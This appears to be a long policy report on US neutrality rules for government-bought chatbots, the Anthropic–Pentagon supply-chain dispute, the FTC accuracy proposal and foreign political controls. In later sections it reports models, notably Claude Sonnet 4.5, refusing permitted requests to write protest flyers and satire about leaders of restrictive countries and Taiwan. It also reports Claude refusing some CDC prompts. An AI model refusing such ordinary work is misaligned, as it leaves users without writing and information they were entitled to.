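Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to indicate uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments"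 in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The neutrality principle allows a political judgement to be built into a model if the vendor discloses it, for example by showing the agency the system prompt or the results of bias tests. An accidental slant, like the one Miyazaki and Hall traced to the websites that models could read in Japan, doesn't break the rule on encoding judgements, though an agency could still object that the model is not a neutral tool. Disclosure has the same weakness that Fisher and colleagues identified in system transparency, because users can learn about the slant but still get slanted answers.

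The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. The order could still affect other users, because agencies sometimes buy the same models as the public. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

### What vendors must supply

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), numbered M-26-04, explains how agencies should carry out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. His memo repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI", so it doesn't single out any ideology. A model with a hidden conservative slant would break the rule as clearly as one with a progressive slant.

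An agency must request at least four things when it buys a language model:

1. An acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product.
2. A model, system or data card, which often summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores.
3. Tutorials or guides for users.
4. A way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

These are easy to provide. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish usage policies and system cards, and a general inbox is enough for the fourth item. A vendor could supply all four without having tested its model for political slant.

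An agency would learn much more from the optional requests. It may ask for the system prompt, especially any instructions for questions where the evidence is unclear or open to interpretation. It may ask what kinds of output the safety filters block, which could help show whether they block one political side more often than the other. It may also ask for the results of bias tests, for which Vought suggests paired prompts on political topics as one method. Vendors may have to disclose any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would matter particularly for models built on Chinese ones.

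Vought sets no minimum score and requires no specific test, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The lack of a fixed standard follows from the order, which told the budget office to let vendors take different approaches.

Agencies must make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single biased answer doesn't end a contract. Under the order, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, and if the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system. The agency initially decides what counts as a violation, and vendors who depend on government contracts may not want to dispute its decision.

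Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems as far as they can.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency carried out the memo. The department issued its instructions on May 8, about two months after the deadline, and they are stricter than the memo requires. Vendors must test for political bias, check every year that the system still complies, and correct any systematic bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or stop using parts of the system. The instructions don't yet cover the large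 contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

There seems to be no public case of an agency enforcing the principles by ending a contract over a chatbot's political answers. Neither the order nor the memo requires agencies to publish complaints or corrections, so some vendors may have changed their products without the public knowing.

### Whether truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict

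Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot whether humans are causing global warming. Under the executive order's wording, the two principles don't conflict. A plain yes is truthful. The fact that more Democrats than Republicans agree with that answer doesn't mean it has been manipulated in favour of a dogma. The model should express uncertainty only where the evidence is uncertain, such as about the exact pace of future warming.

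The Department of Energy's contract clause is harder to reconcile with that answer. It requires vendors to ensure that a model's default responses do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The belief that humans are not responsible for warming is a viewpoint, and a correct answer disadvantages it. The clause is also less strict about accuracy than neutrality, since it requires vendors only to use "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. A cautious vendor might therefore decide that false balance was the safer choice.

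The department probably doesn't want that, since the same clause calls for "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs". The department could remove the doubt by adding to the clause that a well-supported statement of fact does not disadvantage a viewpoint.

The order's definition of DEI creates a similar problem. If a user asks whether researchers have found unconscious bias in hiring, an accurate answer has to describe the research and any serious doubts about it. But the order lists unconscious bias among the concepts that make up DEI and calls DEI a dogma. A fair summary of the research shouldn't violate either principle, though a vendor might still have its model avoid the subject. Vought left DEI out of the memo, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the order is still in force.

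Neither document ranks the two principles. Vought comes closest, with the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. Few people would disagree about that case, but it does not show which principle should take priority on climate change or hiring.

### The draft clause on refusals

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts that many agencies use, drafted its own contract clause. The draft would have barred an AI system from refusing requests on the basis of its vendor's "discretionary policies". The agency removed that ban in a June revision.

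The March wording would have affected much more than political answers. Many content limits are discretionary, meaning no law requires them. For example, a chatbot that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is usually following its developer's policy. A vendor that took the draft literally might therefore have had to remove safety limits along with any political ones.

Agencies have a reason to complain about refusals, since a public health agency, for example, may need answers about diseases that a developer would not give to everyone. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model suitable for the CDC's work, and the court found no sign that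 the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome. Adjusting the limits for a customer with a legitimate need solved the problem without a general ban on refusals. Under Vought's memo, agencies can also ask, before buying a model, what its filters block.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's best-known dispute with the government was about limits on how customers may use its models, rather than about the models refusing requests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the department had much looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

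Two prohibitions remained, one on the mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person controlling them. Both existed only in the contract. According to the district court, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Officials argued that the law and the elected government should determine how the military fights, and that no supplier should hold a veto. They also feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception, which would be hard in combat. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited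 purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

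The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The argument is especially strong on surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly that the law is out of date, a fault that legislators normally correct. Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons, because a developer knows a good deal about how its own model fails. The department could also have protected its authority by buying from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

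### How the government penalised Anthropic

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers who endanger its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

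Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

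Hegseth made the designation official on March 3, under two laws. In a four-page memorandum justifying it, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its power to alter its models and its "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. He also described a recent incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The incident was the most concrete reason Michael gave for fearing that Anthropic might interfere, but Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

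The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. On March 9 it filed two lawsuits, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

Anthropic won one early ruling and lost another. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations, but she did not require the department to use Claude. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military purchasing during an active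 conflict.

### Two courts and two laws

Both courts have since ruled on the merits.

| | District court, San Francisco, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who poses a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
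| Did the law cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down this designation and both wider bans | Left the other designation in force |

Lin decided the main claims in Anthropic's favor. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Anthropic lost its claims against some agencies and a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

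The Pentagon changed its argument as the case went on. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it could not access a model after delivery, which the government did not rebut. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the department's true concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, not that it had real-time access. Lin saw this change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She added that the department tests each new version before using it, and that she found no explanation in the record for why those tests would miss the tampering.

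The appeals court gave the Pentagon's second argument more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". At the hearing in May, Rao had called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

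Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that it refers to deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Her reading better explains why Congress wrote a law about supply-chain security rather than contract disputes. The majority's reading is closer to the meaning of "manipulate" on its own, but it extends the law to almost any developer that limits what its model will do.

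The courts disagree about the government's motive but not about the definition, since the two laws are worded differently and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Michael's memorandum, which says the risk grew as Anthropic argued its case in the press, supports Lin's view. The two prohibitions had also been in place for two years, and in that time the company passed an 18-month vetting for Top Secret clearance. The appeals court's view also has support, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term before Amodei publicly refused it.

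The refusal probably started the conflict, and the public argument made the penalty harsher. A disagreement over terms can explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but not the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in the statute. In April the administration was still discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government might reply that it can accept a supplier's help in finding software flaws without trusting that supplier in combat.

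Supporters of the Pentagon criticised the August ruling. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Lin's ruling still allows the department to remove that uncertainty simply by choosing another supplier.

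Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation and the two wider bans.

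### Safety limits and slanted answers

When Trump signed the order against "woke AI" in July 2025, he cited false pictures and one-sided answers as examples. Seven months later, he called Anthropic woke over contract terms. Michael's memorandum warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases", but the designation was not based on any politically slanted answer.

A model can be even-handed and still come with strict use limits. Claude was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's own tests while both prohibitions applied. A model sold for every lawful use could still give slanted answers about abortion or taxes. In its rules on neutral AI, the government also assumes that vendors limit how customers use their products. The first document Vought's memo requires is an acceptable use policy, the same kind of document the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change.

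The dispute is therefore good evidence that a developer that refuses a government's terms to keep a safety limit can lose far more than one contract, at least under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other developers may respond by promising fewer limits, and outsiders might not notice because there would be no refusal or lawsuit.

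The dispute is much weaker evidence about slant. Neither court had to decide whether the government may demand politically neutral answers from its suppliers, so this litigation hasn't tested the Unbiased AI Principles. A company that the president calls "Radical Left" might be tempted to move its chatbot's answers to the right, but the rulings don't address whether Anthropic did. Researchers could check by running the same paired prompts on versions of Claude from before and after February 2026.

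## Rules that reach every chatbot: consumer protection and governments abroad

The Unbiased AI Principles bind only companies that sell to the US government, but every developer has to obey consumer protection law and the laws of other countries where people use its chatbot. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed using that ban against chatbots with a hidden slant. Several foreign governments had already taken action over chatbots' political answers.

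### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains how the agency would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" conduct, to companies that market AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning, which has four steps:

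1. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim, such as a political one, misleads those consumers.
4. The company can avoid this by telling users clearly what it is doing.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct supposed "historical injustices". Google's tuning of Gemini in 2024 to make the people in its pictures more ethnically varied partly fits this example. But the FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering, so Google could argue that the false historical pictures were a technical fault.

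Ordinary invented facts, such as Gemma's accusation against Senator Blackburn, don't violate Section 5 under this theory, although a company could still get into trouble for understating how often they occur. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that safety limits that block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks also raise no issue for the FTC. Many other limits, such as a refusal to write a savage attack on a religion, are less clear. A refusal is less likely to deceive than a slanted answer because the user can see it, unless the model gives a false reason for it.

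Disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The more a practice differs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, adds that the FTC objects to companies changing outputs in response to political or public pressure. If the FTC applied that objection evenly, it would cover a company that quietly moved its chatbot to the right to please the president as well as one that moved it to the left to please its staff.

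### Executive Order 14365 and Colorado's law

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to write the statement and explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required AI companies to avoid disparate impact. This means worse results for one group, such as older job applicants, even if nobody intended them.

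Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed those rules when the FTC published its draft. A replacement became law in May 2026. The FTC argues that the replacement raises similar concerns, because a developer may still be liable if its customers use a model in ways that discriminate. If the developer adjusted the model's answers to reduce that risk without telling users, the FTC would regard this as deception, and obeying state law would be no defence. In its press release, the FTC (2026) describes a law of this kind as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", meaning that federal law would displace the conflicting parts even though Congress never said so.

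The Colorado dispute is mostly about decisions on jobs, housing, loans and health care, not political answers. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank applicants, and the developer adjusts it to stop it marking down older people. The FTC could call this a distortion, while Colorado could call it preventing discrimination. Whether the adjustment makes the ranking less accurate depends on whether the original scores predicted job performance or merely reflected past prejudice. Either government would have to examine the particular system to find out.

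The FTC's fourth step also weakens its claim against Colorado. If clear disclosure is enough to avoid deceiving users, a developer can adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and tell them it has done so. Arnold & Porter expects the states to argue this, and thinks the FTC might reply that such changes are hard to disclose fully, so state laws like Colorado's still obstruct the purpose of the federal law.

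### Objections from left and right

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, want the FTC to withdraw the statement. Their main objection is that the First Amendment protects the choices developers make in training a model, as it protects an editor's choices. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to display as protected expression. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that they have implicitly promised the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

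They also argue that the statement is partisan. Its examples of distortion are correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", both goals associated with the left. They warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works well for explicit promises, such as OpenAI's promise to keep its own system messages in ChatGPT objective. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to favour one party, the FTC could treat the broken promise as ordinary deception without deciding which political answers are correct.

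The reply is much weaker for implied promises. Tech Policy Press observes that under the FTC's theory, a company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes if it never suggests otherwise. But the statement also treats ordinary marketing about distilling human knowledge as an implicit promise of unbiased answers. By that standard, almost every developer has made the promise, and the FTC must judge the chatbots' answers to decide who has broken it.

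EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, makes the most forceful objection on legal authority. It argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws, that Congress has repeatedly declined to do so, and that an agency can't do it with a policy statement. EPIC adds that companies don't deceive consumers by obeying a law meant to protect them, and that many state laws require companies to disclose more about their AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations have also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

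Critics also find the statement too vague to follow. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that it doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". Public Knowledge and its partners accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease from scans, because doctors can check the result. They say the term becomes incoherent when applied to a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, because one request can have many good responses. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems, because no neutral, finished model exists before developers start making choices.

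This is right about whole models but goes too far if it means that accuracy never applies. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline is inaccurate by any definition. The statement would be easier to defend if it covered only factual questions with checkable answers, but it would then barely cover the value questions that prompt most complaints of slant.

Free-market groups share many of these worries. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), agrees with the FTC that differing state rules burden companies, which can't build fifty versions of a model, but it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, warn that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the remaining regulator still burdens expression.

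### The case for the proposal

The best argument for the FTC's approach is that users can't see a system prompt or a reward model. If a company secretly instructs its chatbot to play down one party's scandals, the company may not lose business, because its customers don't know. A rule against hidden steering would still let companies take any political position they disclose.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, calls the proposal an important step in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but says it overlooks foreign governments, whose media are free to read and therefore easy for AI systems to use. FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of an adversary such as Russia or China.

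A label on sources would address a kind of slant that the FTC's theory misses, since a developer may not have intended it. It also wouldn't require anyone to rule on which answer is true. But it would be difficult to decide when an answer relies "heavily" on a source, especially if the model absorbed the material in training and cites nothing.

The FTC stopped taking comments on its proposed statement on July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. A draft can still influence companies. The law firm Steptoe (2026) suggests that companies already consider whether their public statements about accuracy match what they train their models to do. Public Knowledge and its partners fear that developers will change political answers to avoid an investigation, without any court examining the demand.

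### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Missouri had tried a similar approach a year earlier. In July 2025 its Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last. Bailey demanded internal documents and suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law by presenting such answers as fact.

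Bailey pointed to Trump's support for Israel as evidence that the rankings were wrong. But the order was not a factual error like a false date, because it depends on how much weight one gives to foreign policy, remarks about Jewish voters and the conduct of a president's supporters. A chatbot that produced such a ranking without explaining its criteria deserved criticism, whichever president came last.

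Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had declined to rank the presidents, so refusing did not protect the company from the inquiry. There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit or settlement, so the case shows how a state can pressure a developer but not whether a court would accept the legal theory.

### China's tests before release

China sets political requirements for chatbots directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. An earlier draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final version requires only that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy.

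A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining the state to discrimination and commercial wrongdoing, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Two more question banks measure refusals.

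| Question bank | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The second quota stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. Anthropic similarly tests both prohibited and legitimate election requests, but for a different purpose. A Chinese model can meet the quota by repeating the government's position, and an accurate answer on a subject such as the Tiananmen Square massacre could make it fail.

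Some evidence of the effect comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which refused, evaded or gave the government's line on most of the questions García-Ferrero and colleagues asked about sensitive Chinese politics. The researchers had no version trained without regard to Chinese rules for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much of this behavior the law had caused. Alibaba might have been cautious even without a formal quota.

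### India's advisory

India briefly asked for something closer to China's approach. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts considered fascist, but it was much more guarded when asked the same question about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. This contrast gave stronger grounds for complaint than the answer about Modi alone, because it suggested that Gemini treated similar questions differently.

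Google said it had quickly addressed the problem and that Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and politics. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the technology minister, replied that unreliability did not exempt a company from the law. On March 1 the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory also said AI must not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

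Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the advisory could have covered all of them, and start-ups protested. Chandrasekhar said it was meant only for large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. The new version kept the warning about bias and elections. Lawyers doubted whether either version was binding.

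Between the two versions, on March 12, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers about India's upcoming election. The timing suggests that the row may have influenced Google, but the company had announced similar restrictions for the United States in December 2023. The restrictions reduced the risk of slanted answers, but they also meant that Indian voters got fewer useful ones.

### European and Turkish action over Grok

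Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission after its posts in July 2025 insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The Commission called in representatives of X.

The Commission's power over Grok comes mainly from the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to do so before launching any feature likely to seriously affect those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The law does not require chatbots to be neutral, so a platform could in principle offer an openly partisan one if it dealt with the risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks, prompted by sexualised images rather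 than political answers.

Holocaust denial is a crime in France. In November 2025, Grok falsely claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were built for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. Accuracy, safety and the law did not conflict in this case, so xAI had nothing to gain by defending the answer, and Grok later acknowledged that it was wrong.

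Turkey responded more quickly, and in a way that is much harder to reconcile with free debate. On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara ordered a block on Grok content that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Some of the posts were crude abuse that most developers would want to prevent. But insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and prosecutors have used the law against ordinary critics. A developer that trained its model to avoid any risk under that law would also suppress fair criticism of Erdoğan.

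### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

A study covered by the Associated Press in July 2026 suggests that some models already hold back in this way, even for users in other countries. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the study, led by board member Nicolas Suzor.

The researchers chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They wrote seven prompts about four leaders or institutions in each place and repeated each prompt five times. In March 2026 they sent the prompts in English from Australia and received 13,524 responses.

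Two of the prompts were for critical pieces, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, models refused 34 per cent of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent about the others, but refusal rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
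| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused every request for a flyer against China's Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince, sometimes saying that it did not write such material about any political leader. The same model did well on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, so a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still treat Trump and Xi very differently.

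In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor infers that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions" of these governments. Some answers support that inference, such as when Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the Thai king, citing the country's laws against insulting royalty. But the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason does not reliably explain its behaviour, and that the cause could be the training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions.

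Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the gap. The flyer prompt begins with a statement that there is a protest in the country concerned, so a model might assume that the user is there and could be arrested. Consistent with this, models refused flyers more often than limericks. Local law also does not easily explain the refusals about Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four free countries. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with tension between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

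The refusals don't seem to come from sympathy with authoritarian governments. When the researchers asked for opinions, models were more likely to say that people should support the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but often because of the danger. Whatever the reason for a refusal, the user still doesn't get the flyer they asked for, and the caution doesn't benefit someone who is safe in Brisbane.

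The researchers tested models through developer interfaces with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so the results may differ from those in the companies' apps. Criticism also rested on only two prompts. Even so, *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts this evidence of a real problem with the FTC's "speculative" premise that companies secretly distort their models for ideological reasons.

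Censorship can also affect a model through its training data, without any demand on its developer. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a separate study in *Nature* of models trained on text from countries where the state influences the media. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, so a law against deliberate steering would not cover this slant.

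### Demands before and after release

China alone among these governments makes political content a condition of release. The others mostly act after an answer has caused offence.

| Government | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| US, FTC proposal | Disclose steering that users wouldn't expect | Investigation for deception |
| Missouri | No requirement | Demand for documents, possible consumer protection case |
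| China | Security assessment, registration, tests with quotas | Stop illegal output, retrain the model, report to the authorities |
| India, revised advisory | Label unreliable models | Action under existing rules on unlawful content |
| European Union | Large platforms assess the risks of major new features | Investigation, fines |
| Turkey | No specific test | Blocked posts, criminal investigation |

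Tests before release give developers a definite target, but whoever writes the questions decides what counts as a good answer. In China, that is the government, which the answers may criticise. When governments act after release instead, developers have more freedom at launch but may have to guess what will offend an official. Those who guess cautiously will make their models refuse more than any law requires.

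These legal texts indicate what governments want, but they are poor evidence of how models behave. Chinese models show the clearest signs of political restriction, but Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as DeepSeek's models did. India's advisory coincided with new limits on Gemini, but Google had already introduced those limits elsewhere. No one has published a comparison of a model's answers before and after the FTC's proposal or the Missouri inquiry.

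Turkey comes closest to a test, because its court issued the order in July 2025 and the Oversight Board ran its prompts eight months later. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests to criticise Erdoğan or other Turkish authorities, so the order evidently hadn't led that model to avoid the subject, at least for a user in Australia. X may still have blocked particular posts inside Turkey while leaving them visible elsewhere.

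## Market and polling evidence: competition and public reaction

Governments can punish a developer for its politics, and so can customers, by switching to another chatbot. Competition for customers could push developers towards neutral products that suit everyone or towards partisan products that please part of the public. It could also push them to release models sooner, with less testing.

### What users say they want

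AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, reported in October 2026 that 21 per cent of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The figure includes people who only planned to, so fewer than one in five may have used AI this way.

A 2025 survey on perceived bias by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gives developers a commercial reason to be neutral. Harrison reports that participants trusted neutrally worded answers more and were more likely to consider using the model that produced them. However, people who say they would consider a product often don't switch to it, and companies have since replaced the models in the survey.

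Politics also has little to do with why most people pay for a chatbot. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a report from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that only 4.5 per cent of US consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. The top tenth of spenders account for about half of consumer spending on AI, and they mostly want help with coding, office work and creative projects. A developer would probably lose more of this money by falling behind at coding than by giving politically slanted answers.

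### Why newspapers lean like their readers

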